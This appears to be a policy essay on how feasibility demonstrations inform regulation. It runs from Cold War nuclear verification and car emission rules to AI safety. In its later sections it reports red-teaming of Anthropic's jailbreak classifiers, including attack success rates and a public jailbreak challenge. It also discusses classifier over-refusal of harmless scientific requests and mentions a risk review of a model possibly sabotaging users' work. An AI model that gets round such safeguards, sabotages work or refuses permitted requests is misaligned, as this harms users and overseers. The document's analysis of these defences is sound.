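The two governments organised their own demonstration after talks in Geneva in 1987. The United States wanted to measure the power of explosions with a method called CORRTEX, and the Soviet Union preferred seismic methods. In December they agreed that either side could use either method, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. They also agreed in advance that the test explosions would be between 100 and 150 kilotons and that, if the methods proved accurate, they would write them into the verification rules of the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions.

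To measure an underground nuclear explosion with CORRTEX, scientists lower a cable into a second hole close to the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it travels upwards. A more powerful bomb sends out a faster shock wave close to the explosion, so how fast it crushes the cable gives the size of the explosion. The method requires foreigners to work within metres of another country's nuclear device, which is far more intrusive than a seismometer 200 kilometres away.

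Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Ifft writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that both sides were satisfied. He was deputy head of the American delegation that negotiated the treaty in 1974.

The verification protocol followed in June 1990. Each country had to announce all its tests in advance. The other could measure any explosion above 50 kilotons with CORRTEX, inspect the site for tests above 35 kilotons, and collect data on specified tests from three seismic stations inside the testing country. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990. The two governments had little chance to use the protocol because both soon stopped testing. Soviet monitors measured two American tests, and the Americans never measured a Soviet one under the new rules.

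The joint experiment convinced the people who took part, but outsiders could not check it. The US government kept the results secret, along with data the two countries had exchanged on the exact sizes of five older tests each. Cochran complained to the Senate that the secrecy was hampering independent research, and said the Soviets did not object to publication. A demonstration can therefore be good enough for the parties to sign a treaty while giving everyone else very little evidence.

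### Whether the demonstrations moved the talks

There is good reason to think the 1988 experiment mattered. The two governments had agreed beforehand to adopt its methods if they worked. They did, and the protocol included them. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making ratification possible.

The effect of the private project is harder to judge, though it visibly influenced Congress. On 8 August 1986, a month after the Americans arrived in Kazakhstan, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC attributed the vote partly to moderates, including Les Aspin, who saw the project as a sign of a possible change in the Soviet attitude to verification. That is the group's own account of its success, but the timing fits. House and Senate negotiators dropped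 the measure just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October, so it did not become law.

Congress forced a halt to American nuclear testing in 1992. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) traces the halt to the 1986 vote. All three took part in the events. Other causes were clearly at work too, since by 1992 the Cold War had ended and Russia had stopped testing.

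The private project also gave the treaty's negotiators, at the least, working stations to choose from. Under a second agreement with the Soviet Academy in 1987, the NRDC helped set up new stations elsewhere in the Soviet Union, and a programme funded by the US government took over the work in 1988. The protocol named three Soviet stations for American use, and two of them, Arti and Obninsk, came from that second agreement.

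The case against a larger role for the NRDC project is fairly strong. Ifft doesn't mention the NRDC. In his account, the talks restarted in 1986 because Reagan offered to discuss further limits once the old treaty's verification problems were solved, and the negotiators then took advantage of Gorbachev's openness. The Reagan and Bush administrations ignored calls to join the moratorium and insisted on CORRTEX, which the NRDC had not demonstrated. Gorbachev's willingness to admit inspectors may have led to both the private project and the treaty, in which case the project did not cause the treaty.

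The NRDC wanted to show that a complete ban was verifiable, but the governments negotiated a protocol that only made it easier to check a limit of 150 kilotons. Cochran argued that the administration had insisted on better measurement of large tests to stall a ban. He quoted Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who had written in 1988 that time spent on "discussions and experimentation" with such techniques would make a ban easier to resist. Van der Vink and Paine similarly accuse opponents of a ban of misrepresenting the uncertainty in seismic measurements. An official demonstration can thus delay a strict rule if the organisers choose to demonstrate a weaker one.

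Historians disagree about how much influence scientists and peace groups had. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that they made an important difference to Soviet policy, while many observers think their influence was negligible. The evidence suggests that the 1986 project helped its supporters in Congress far more than it changed the administration's position. It removed one claim of infeasibility, but the administration had other reasons to keep testing.

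### Australia's trial of age checks

In November 2024 the Australian parliament banned children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The law took effect on 10 December 2025 and required the platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s out. The government had commissioned a trial to find out whether it was technically feasible to do this without demanding identity papers from every adult.

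The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that tests and certifies age-checking products, ran the Age Assurance Technology Trial. The trial examined more than 60 technologies from 48 providers. Some verified a date of birth from an identity document, some estimated age from a face or voice, and others inferred it from information such as how long someone had used an email address. It also covered parental controls and combinations of methods. The evaluators checked the providers' claims against international standards and tested products on people, including more than 1,000 school students.

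The trial's final report (2025) concluded that age checks could be done in Australia privately and effectively, and found no substantial technological barrier to doing so. It also found that no single method suited every situation. Some providers were collecting more personal data than they needed because they expected that regulators or the police might ask for it.

Estimating age from a face was least reliable close to the age limit. According to the final report, such checks wrongly judged 8.5% of 16-year-olds and 2.6% of 17-year-olds to be under 16. If 300,000 16-year-olds had to pass a face check and had no second chance, about 25,500 would be refused an account they were entitled to. The opposite error lets underage children open accounts. During the trial, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that face checks had estimated students' ages to within 18 months in only 85%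 of cases, and had placed some 15-year-olds in their twenties or thirties.

Critics objected that the optimistic headline did not fit these figures. The organisers had announced in June 2025 that age checks could be done, but did not publish the detailed results until about two months later. The headline and the figures are compatible, because "can be done" is a weak claim. The government had set no maximum error rate for the products, so nobody could say in advance what result would count as failure.

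A sceptic could also object that the providers volunteered, so the results may make the industry look better than it is, and that the company running the trial makes its money by certifying age checks, so it would benefit from their wider use. This commercial interest doesn't make its measurements wrong, but it is a reason to read the error rates more closely than the conclusion.

The trial came too late to influence whether parliament passed the law, but it did influence how the regulator applied it. In September 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, who enforces the ban, issued guidance that drew on the trial. The guidance set no required level of accuracy and let platforms choose their own methods. It encouraged them to layer several methods, for example by offering another check when a facial age estimate is uncertain. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted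 about 4.7 million accounts. That figure shows that companies could act at scale, but not how many children stayed online or how many older teenagers lost access by mistake.

### Two AI companies test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. They had chosen each other, and each designed its own tests. Both used the interface available to outside developers, with some safeguards around the models relaxed so that filters would not interrupt the tests. Neither tested the other's unreleased models.

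Anthropic's researchers found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than their own models in most of their tests. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI's researchers found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which meant they gave few false answers but were less useful.

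A company is more believable when it praises a competitor or reports faults in its own products than when it praises itself. The exercise also answers the claim that competitors could never test each other without exposing trade secrets, at least for models already on sale, but it doesn't show that they could safely share unreleased ones. A sceptic can also object that either company could have declined to take part, and that a future pair might agree not to publish anything embarrassing. The Soviet and American governments had far stronger reasons to distrust each other than the two companies did, and each brought its own instruments to the other's test site.

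### Outside review of risk reports

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has unusually detailed rules for outside review. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and in some circumstances at least one outside organisation must publish a commentary on it.

Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it must consult its board and get approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers also should not be teams whose revenue and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, but this rule would allow a team that depends mostly on them.

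The reviewers receive the full report, apart from anything the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They get it within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must keep secrets such as a model's design and size, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They can read the report and ask follow-up questions, but the policy does not guarantee them the means to repeat the company's tests, so they may spot a badly designed test but miss one that was run badly and described well.

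A review is compulsory only if the report covers a model able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The trust can ask for a review at other times. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its models did not yet require one but that it was running pilots. METR had published a review of one pilot in October 2025. That pilot was a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users' work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument.

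That pilot is better evidence than the policy, because a rule about future reviews doesn't show that anyone can carry them out. The policy even helps the other side a little, because in it Anthropic concedes that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for this kind of review and calls its approach an experiment. A developer could quote that concession to claim the European code's exception for companies unable to find adequate experts.

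### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and could in principle watch a test as it happens instead of reading about it afterwards. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed the company to admitting such evaluators from outside organisations. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month both companies also signed the voluntary White House accord, which provides for an external auditor or evaluator.

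Like the signatures on the European code, these are only promises until an evaluator has worked inside a company and published an account of what happened. The account would have to cover who chose and paid the evaluator, which models and records she could see, and whether the company could remove her or delay her findings. These conditions matter because access can be restricted even after it is granted, as it was for the seismologists in Kazakhstan, who had to switch off their equipment during Soviet nuclear tests.

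### What makes a demonstration checkable

Even a demonstrator with a strong interest in the result can produce evidence that others can rely on, if it makes the work easy to check. For example, it can fix the criteria in advance, as the American and Soviet governments did in 1987 when they agreed on the size of the explosions and on what they would do if the measurements were accurate. Before testing a filter, a company could similarly publish the highest share of harmless requests it may block and the lowest share of dangerous ones it must stop.

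Reports of failures matter because anyone who tries often enough will succeed by luck. Suppose a useless safeguard has a one-in-ten chance of passing a test. If a company tries ten useless versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A negotiator who sees only the version that passed will think the method works, but would ask for another test after seeing all ten results.

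The demonstrator should also describe the conditions, including any that made success easier. For the Kazakh stations, this means reporting that both teams knew about the explosions in advance and that the Soviets switched off the equipment before nuclear tests. For an AI safeguard, it means reporting how long attackers had, what they knew about the system and whether they were paid to succeed.

The best check on a demonstration is to have someone else repeat it, but this is usually also the most expensive. The seismic project included some repetition, since the scientists built a matching network in Nevada and a Soviet team brought its own recording system to one of the stations there. Academics can't easily repeat a test on an unreleased AI model, because only the developer has it. A drafter who wants to rely on such a test could require the developer to keep the exact version of the model,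 the test questions and the full record of results, so that a reviewer the developer didn't choose can run the test again.

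## Why companies show or hide what they can do

A reviewer can rerun only the tests that a company has disclosed, so how far negotiators can trust demonstrations also depends on which ones companies choose to run and publish. Senator Thomas Eagleton complained about this in March 1972 at a hearing printed in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Implementation of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970* (1972). He called the car makers and the National Academy of Sciences "a nice mutual admiration society" because the four American car makers that testified all relied mainly on an Academy report, and the Academy had said it relied mainly on the car makers for its data.

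A company may keep quiet about a safety measure it has got to work, because a regulator who learns of it could make it mandatory. If the requirement would hurt competitors more than the company itself, the company has a reason to publicise the measure. Economists have studied both incentives since the 1980s, mostly in pollution regulation.

### Hiding a success to avoid a stricter rule

A salesman who beats his target may get a higher one next year, so he has a reason not to beat it by much. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, applied the idea to car makers under technology-forcing rules. In Yao's model, as Puller (2006) summarises it in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, the industry acts as a single decision-maker. The regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance and does not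 know how much the industry could achieve. Yao found that such an industry has an incentive to invest too little, because the regulator can't easily tell a hard problem from a lack of effort and may relax the standard in either case.

A threat to enforce the rule anyway is not very credible. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, pointed out that some rules require firms to invest before they take effect, and enforcing these rules can be very costly to society if the firms haven't invested. Ruckelshaus had this problem with Chrysler in 1973.

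Puller asked what changes when firms compete. In his model, the regulator announces a standard and each firm decides how much to spend on making compliance cheaper. The regulator revises the standard after seeing the results, and then the firms compete for customers. The regulator wants the best combined outcome for firms, buyers and the people harmed by pollution. Everyone knows everyone else's costs, so a firm can't conceal a finished invention, but it can decide not to develop one.

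He calculated the results for a monopoly and for two identical competitors:

| Market and type of standard | Pollution cut required | Level of innovation | Share of the possible benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, standard fixed in advance | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm, standard open to revision | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms, standard fixed in advance | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms, standard open to revision | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

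In Puller's model, if the regulator can revise the standard, the monopolist does not innovate. Two competitors innovate almost as much as they would under a fixed standard, because if one held back, its rival might innovate and prompt a stricter rule, leaving the firm that held back with the higher costs. Puller warned that the results are sensitive to the numbers and equations he chose, and he did not try to generalise them.

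The protection competition gives also depends on firms being unable to copy each other. When Puller let 80% of each firm's technology leak to the other, both stopped innovating and the required cut fell to 90%. Developers can often copy an AI safeguard once they know how it works, so competition may encourage safeguards less than it encourages cleaner engines.

Some AI rules could create a ratchet, in which a developer that shows a measure is feasible is then required to use it. To avoid a new duty, a developer subject to the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation might hide a stronger measure, and one subject to the European marking code might hide a way to watermark short texts. A regulator could weaken this incentive by promising not to change the requirement for a few years, though a later government might not keep the promise.

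### Showing a success to burden competitors

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes the opposite incentive. In its model, a dominant firm competes with many small firms that sell at the market price. The dominant firm can raise everyone's costs, for example by getting the government to impose a product standard. The small firms then produce less, and the price rises. The strategy is profitable if, at the dominant firm's original output, the price rises by more than the firm's average cost does.

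Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, and a 1% rise in price leads buyers to purchase 0.5% less and the small firms to supply 1% more. The price then rises by half of any increase in the small firms' costs. A rule that costs the small firms $6 per unit and the dominant firm $2 would raise the price by $3, so the dominant firm would earn $1 more per unit.

Unlike a price war, this strategy works even if no rival goes out of business, and the dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory standard might exclude rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator". Buyers usually lose because prices go up. But Salop and Scheffman's measure of welfare includes only buyers and firms. A safety rule may also protect other people, so it can enrich the dominant firm and still be worth having.

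The chemical company DuPont may be an example. According to Puller, it spent more than $400 million developing substitutes for CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and then supported international limits on CFCs. Smaller producers were far behind in finding substitutes.

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, added a government that does not know what compliance costs. His model has two firms, two periods, and a clean technology that costs more than the dirty one. The clean technology may be cheap or expensive, but it always costs firm 1 less than firm 2. Both firms know whether it is cheap. The government wants to require it only if it is cheap, and at first thinks this is too unlikely to justify a requirement.

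Firm 1 would gain from the rule in either case, so the government learns nothing from hearing it say that compliance is cheap. Adopting the clean technology voluntarily in the first period is more convincing because it costs firm 1 money. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much firm 1 values its profits in the second period, when the rule might apply:

- If it values them little, it never adopts early, and the government may miss a rule worth having.
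- If it values them moderately, it adopts early only when the technology is cheap. The government can then trust the signal.
- If it values them highly, it may also adopt early when the technology is expensive, hoping to be mistaken for a low-cost firm. The government may then impose a rule that does more harm than good.

In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, this bluffing can begin once the second period matters more than 1.65 times as much as the first, which is plausible for a law that could last for decades. A bluffing firm has still adopted the practice, so the first premise of the feasibility argument is true. The government is mistaken about the second premise, that other firms can adopt the practice at acceptable cost.

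Denicolò called his conditions restrictive and accepted that firms also adopt practices early to please customers or to head off a stricter law. A company trying to head off a law would presumably not lobby for it, so whether a company lobbies for a law is some evidence of its motive.

### A two-firm example

Suppose firms A and B sell AI systems, and a regulator is considering whether to require a safeguard. The safeguard would cost A $2 million a year and B $6 million. The regulator will impose the rule only if it sees proof that someone can build the safeguard.

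If A keeps quiet, there is no rule. If A demonstrates the safeguard, there is a rule and A has to pay 2, but B's burden is 6, so B raises its prices and some of its customers switch to A. A reveals the safeguard only if it gains more than 2 from those customers.

| Share of B's burden that A gains | A's gain | A's net result if it shows | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | −1.4 | stay silent |
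| One third | 2 | 0 | indifferent |
| Half | 3 | +1 | show |

The share of a rival's burden that a firm captures as gain depends on how closely the two compete. If A sells to banks and B to hospitals, A will gain almost nothing from B's burden. B would never supply the proof, because the rule would cost it 6 and it would gain only 2 even if it captured all of A's burden.

A doesn't consider the public interest when deciding whether to provide the proof. The rule costs the two firms 8 in total, so it is worth having if it prevents 20 of harm but not if it prevents 5. But A provides the proof in both cases if it would gain 3 from B's burden, and in neither if it would gain 0.6.

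A's silence is also weak evidence that the safeguard is impossible. Suppose the regulator initially sees a 50% chance that A can build it, and a 40% chance that A would show it if it could. In 100 such cases, A would stay silent in 80, and it could build the safeguard in 30 of those. The regulator should therefore lower its estimate from 50% to about 38%.

Now suppose a university team has a 75% chance of producing the proof by itself. If A would gain only 0.6 from B's burden, A still loses 1.4 by showing the safeguard. If A stays silent, its expected loss is 75% of 1.4, or 1.05, so hiding saves only 0.35. That may not make up for annoying the engineers who want to publish, or for the embarrassment if outsiders achieve what A had called impossible. If the team were certain to succeed, A would save nothing by hiding and might prefer to help write the rule.

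An outsider can also change which firms support the rule. Suppose the team publishes a method that lets B comply for 3 instead of 6, while A's cost stays at 2. If A's gain is half of B's cost, it falls from 3 to 1.5, which no longer covers A's own cost. A would now oppose a rule it used to support, even though the total cost has fallen from 8 to 5.

### The car makers' agreement

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies shared their patents on such controls without charging royalties. According to the government, they had also agreed not to install any new device before a set date.

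They settled that October without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement banned agreements of this kind and restricted the companies' joint statements to regulators about emission standards. No court ruled on whether the allegations were true. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader still treated the conspiracy as fact in *The California Emission Experiment*, where he urged the EPA not to delay the 1975 limits. He also accused the companies of testing incomplete control systems so that the agency would have incomplete data.

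If the government was right, the car makers were acting as the single decision-maker in Yao's model. Sharing patents without royalties would have made things worse, because no company could gain an advantage by inventing. When Puller assumed that the two firms shared all their technology, neither innovated. But sharing can also be innocent, since it lets every company use a good device immediately. Puller thought joint research need not suppress innovation if each member can also do its own research.

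Demonstrations by outsiders did make a difference in California. A 1960 state law required exhaust controls on new cars once officials had approved two workable devices. In early 1964 the car makers said they could not fit controls before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices, all from independent manufacturers, so the requirement would apply to 1966 models. By August the car makers had announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own systems.

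This fits the two-firm example well, because the car makers gained little from holding out once somebody else had supplied the proof. But the independent manufacturers did badly because the car makers didn't buy their devices. A company that expects the same treatment may not develop a device. Puller suggested that public funding for research may be justified where a monopolist has reason to suppress innovation, and the argument seems just as good where competitors act together.

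### General Motors and the electric car

GM showed the Impact, a prototype electric two-seater, in Los Angeles in January 1990. In April its chairman, Roger Smith, said the company intended to produce it. That September the California Air Resources Board adopted its zero-emission mandate, which required cars with no exhaust emissions to make up 2% of large manufacturers' sales in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003.

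Many accounts credit the Impact with persuading the board that such a quota was realistic. That is plausible, because the world's largest car maker's promise to build the car was better evidence than a university prototype. But the board was already preparing much stricter limits for all cars, and California had the worst smog in the country, so the Impact probably influenced the form of the rule more than the decision to act.

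GM soon joined the other car makers in opposing the mandate, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden its rivals. A company worried about the ratchet effect would have hidden the car. GM more likely wanted to impress the public and misjudged how regulators would react. The models leave out this possibility because any firm in them that shows what it can do foresees the regulator's response. Other companies may have learned from GM's experience to be more careful about what they promise.

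The board weakened the mandate repeatedly. In 1996 it dropped the quotas for the years before 2003, and in 1998 it let manufacturers meet more than half of the 10% quota with very clean petrol cars. GM and other companies challenged a further revision in court, and a judge blocked it in 2002. The next year the board let manufacturers comply with a small number of fuel-cell cars, together with hybrids and clean petrol cars. GM leased about 1,100 EV1s, the production version of the Impact, before ending the programme.

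Puller says the board relaxed the schedule because few vehicles that met the standard were commercially feasible. The Impact had shown that an electric car could be quick and pleasant to drive, but not that batteries were cheap enough for one buyer in ten to want an electric car. Low sales could not show whether the companies were unable to sell electric cars or unwilling to try, though campaigners suspected they were unwilling. By 2023, electric cars and plug-in hybrids made up about a quarter of new cars sold in California. Selling such cars in large numbers did become feasible for the industry, but about 20 years after the original deadline.

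### Patents behind a demonstration

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a brake for table saws. It puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity, so the signal changes when someone touches the blade, and a spring then pushes a block of aluminium into the teeth. The blade stops within about five thousandths of a second. Gass demonstrated the brake by pushing a hot dog into a spinning blade, which stopped after barely nicking the hot dog.

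The big tool companies would not license the brake, objecting to its cost and the royalties, among other things. In April 2003 Gass and his colleagues petitioned the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission to require this kind of protection on all table saws. Their company, SawStop, began selling its own saws the following year.

The commission proposed a rule in 2017 and a revised version in 2023. Both versions in principle allowed any design, not only a brake, as long as the cut was no deeper than 3.5 millimetres when a probe standing in for a finger moved into the blade at one metre per second. But SawStop held about a hundred patents, and when Bosch brought out a saw that protected users by dropping the blade below the table, SawStop took Bosch to the US International Trade Commission, which blocked imports of the saw in 2017. Manufacturers could therefore have ended up depending on SawStop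 even under a rule that let them choose their own method.

In 2024, SawStop offered to give up an important patent once a rule took effect. The commission had not adopted one by the end of 2025, more than 22 years after the petition. During that time, table saw injuries sent roughly 30,000 Americans a year to an emergency room.

Gass behaved as Salop and Scheffman would predict, since the rule would have cost his company nothing and raised costs for everyone else. His demonstration was still accurate. The strongest objection to the rule was that it would create a monopoly. Gass could have weakened that objection much earlier by offering a licence, free or at a fixed low price, if the rule passed.

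The saw makers knew about Gass's patents, but Puller describes a company that did not reveal its own. In 1991 the California Air Resources Board was writing standards for cleaner petrol and relied on refiners to show which formulas were affordable. Unocal, an oil company, presented research showing that refiners could reduce emissions fairly cheaply by changing certain properties of the fuel. It did not mention that it had applied for a patent on such fuels. The board adopted standards that overlapped with the patent, and in 1995 Unocal announced that it would collect royalties. Courts set these at 5.75 cents a gallon for refiners that infringed.

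Unocal's research may have been correct about the chemistry, but the board was misled about what compliance would cost everyone else. The Federal Trade Commission brought a complaint in 2003. A judge dismissed it, ruling that the law protects lobbying, but the commission revived it, and Unocal agreed in 2005 to stop enforcing the patents as part of its sale to Chevron. A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring anyone who presents a demonstration to declare related patents and patent applications.

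Another refiner, Arco, was more open about its interest. Arco asked the board to base the standards on a cleaner petrol the company had already developed, while the industry's trade association opposed the standards. Denicolò cites a finding that the industry became more concentrated afterwards, which suggests that Arco may have gained from its rivals' costs.

### The charge of regulatory capture

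Critics often accuse large AI developers of a similar tactic, in which a developer adopts a practice that suits its products and budget, presents it as proof of feasibility, and supports a law requiring it. The law costs the developer almost nothing because it already complies, while smaller competitors have to hire staff and change their systems. The law may also satisfy legislators who would otherwise have demanded more. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, a few weeks after the company had endorsed California's SB 53.

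Companies sometimes seek stricter rules for themselves. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of domestic health and safety standards, describes how they obtain such rules by choosing which scientific information to provide. But a rule can burden only the competitors it covers. The FRONTIER Act's continuing outside assessment, for example, would apply only to the largest developers. One of them could use it against a large rival that had not yet built up the necessary staff and procedures, but not against a start-up.

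A self-interested demonstration may still be accurate. Honda wanted to sell cars, but its engine really did meet the 1975 limits. Such accuracy supports the first premise, but it gives weaker support to the second, because a company will demonstrate what it can do more cheaply than its rivals. It also doesn't justify the company's choice of which practice to demonstrate. If a developer is good at two safety measures and bad at three others, legislators will probably hear about the two, even if the other three would prevent more harm.

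The demonstration's accuracy is easier to check. Someone with no stake in the rule can repeat it, preferably at a company like the competitors that would have to comply.

Negotiators can look at the terms a company asks for to find out whether it is trying to burden its rivals. A company that mainly wants the safety benefit should be willing to explain its method, license any patents cheaply and let others reach the same result in a different way. It should also support some duties that it would find expensive. The two-firm example suggests also checking how the company reacts when somebody finds a cheaper way for its rivals to comply. If it wants the practice to spread, it should be pleased. If its support fades, it was probably counting on the cost to its rivals.

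None of this evidence is conclusive, because a company can have both motives and may accept generous terms just to get the law passed. But negotiators don't always need to know the motive. A rule is worth having, even if its sponsor profits, if outsiders have repeated the result, the other firms can afford to comply, and the rule prevents enough harm to justify the cost. A sincere company can also be wrong about what everyone else should have to do.

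## From company safety frameworks to state and European rules

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. Two years later California passed a law requiring large developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic counts the law as a success for its policy. The law also seems to support the feasibility argument, but only in part, because Anthropic had also demonstrated working safeguards and legislators made much less use of those.

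### The policy and its imitators

The 2023 policy was a series of if-then commitments. If a model became capable of giving serious help with biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined, because the models they were meant for were several generations away. If Anthropic could not meet a level in time, it would pause development and release.

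Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to have better safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic that had adopted such a framework by early 2026. If their count is complete, at least four of the 16 had not kept their promise.

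It is hard to dispute that a company can write a safety framework, so a better test of feasibility is whether it can follow one. Level 3 provided the first serious test of this.

### The safeguards at level 3

Anthropic's level 3 standard (ASL-3) covers security and deployment. The security measures protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, there are more than 100 of these measures. For instance, two people have to approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under that limit, which gives the company a chance to notice.

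The deployment measures are meant to stop users from getting extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated both parts in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed them and said it was acting as a precaution.

The deployment measures rely on classifiers, AI models trained to judge whether a text is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built the first ones. The researchers wrote a list of rules, called a constitution, for what the classifiers should allow, such as high-school chemistry, and what they should block, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example requests and answers to fit the rules, and the researchers had these translated and rephrased for variety. They trained one classifier on the requests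 and another on the answers. The second scores an answer while the main model is still writing it and stops the answer if the score gets too high.

### How well the first classifiers worked

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to answer questions it is supposed to refuse. Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. An amateur trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with many steps, so a single leaked answer would be of limited use.

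Researchers invited 405 people to attack a guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To succeed, attackers had to get answers to all ten forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Nobody succeeded, though the researchers estimate that the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours trying.

That prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be ready for customers, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the research. The researchers then trained an improved version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded Claude model and 4.4% of the time against the guarded one. The share of real requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000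 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

The research used one system to show that the classifiers could withstand determined attackers and another to show that a company could afford them, so a lobbyist who quoted the 3,000 hours alongside the 23.7% would have been describing a safeguard that did not exist.

Anthropic also let the public attack a model guarded by classifiers for a week in February 2025. The classifiers held for five days. Then four participants got the model to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader showed them whether an answer was good enough and the company did not repair the classifiers during the week.

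### A cheaper version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to use it less.

The solution was a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes. The probe checks every conversation with almost no extra computation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the total, to a full classifier. It can be oversensitive because it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

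Suppose that running the full classifier on every conversation takes 100 units of compute. In an earlier two-stage design, the first stage was another classifier that used about a third as much compute and passed on about a tenth of the traffic, for a total of about 33 + 10, or 43 units. With the probe, the total is about 5.5 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier design's total.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a failure as serious if an attacker got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

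| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious failures found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system would add about 1% to computing costs if applied to Claude Opus 4. For a company that spends $100 million a year running its models, that is about $1 million a year, compared with about $24 million for the 2025 classifiers. An objection about cost that was reasonable in spring 2025 was therefore out of date by January 2026.

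The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's reported 87% drop suggests. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with 0.38% the year before. In the side-by-side comparison, the older design refused only 0.073%, so the drop was about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, so biologists and chemists probably face more mistaken refusals than other users. Anthropic lets some users work without the classifiers, which reduces this problem but requires someone to decide whom to trust.

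There is also less evidence that the final system is harder to break than that it is cheaper. If it were as easy to break as the first system in the table, attackers would have found 3.7 serious failures on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by luck. No one in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but expert attackers outside the programme found some for the two-stage system, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

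### Whether other developers could do the same

All the researchers work at Anthropic, which also designed the tests. They thank the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and the non-profit FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system, but the figures in the table come from Anthropic's own programme. A negotiator can be fairly confident that the classifiers exist and run on a commercial product, but less confident about the exact failure rates.

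There is some evidence that other companies can adopt the practice. Anthropic says some now use similar classifiers for biological weapons. Cunningham and colleagues describe one at OpenAI, in which a fast first stage picks out conversations about biology and a slower second stage examines them. These are large companies, and a small developer would have to train and test the classifiers however few customers it had, although the extra 1% would apply only to its own traffic.

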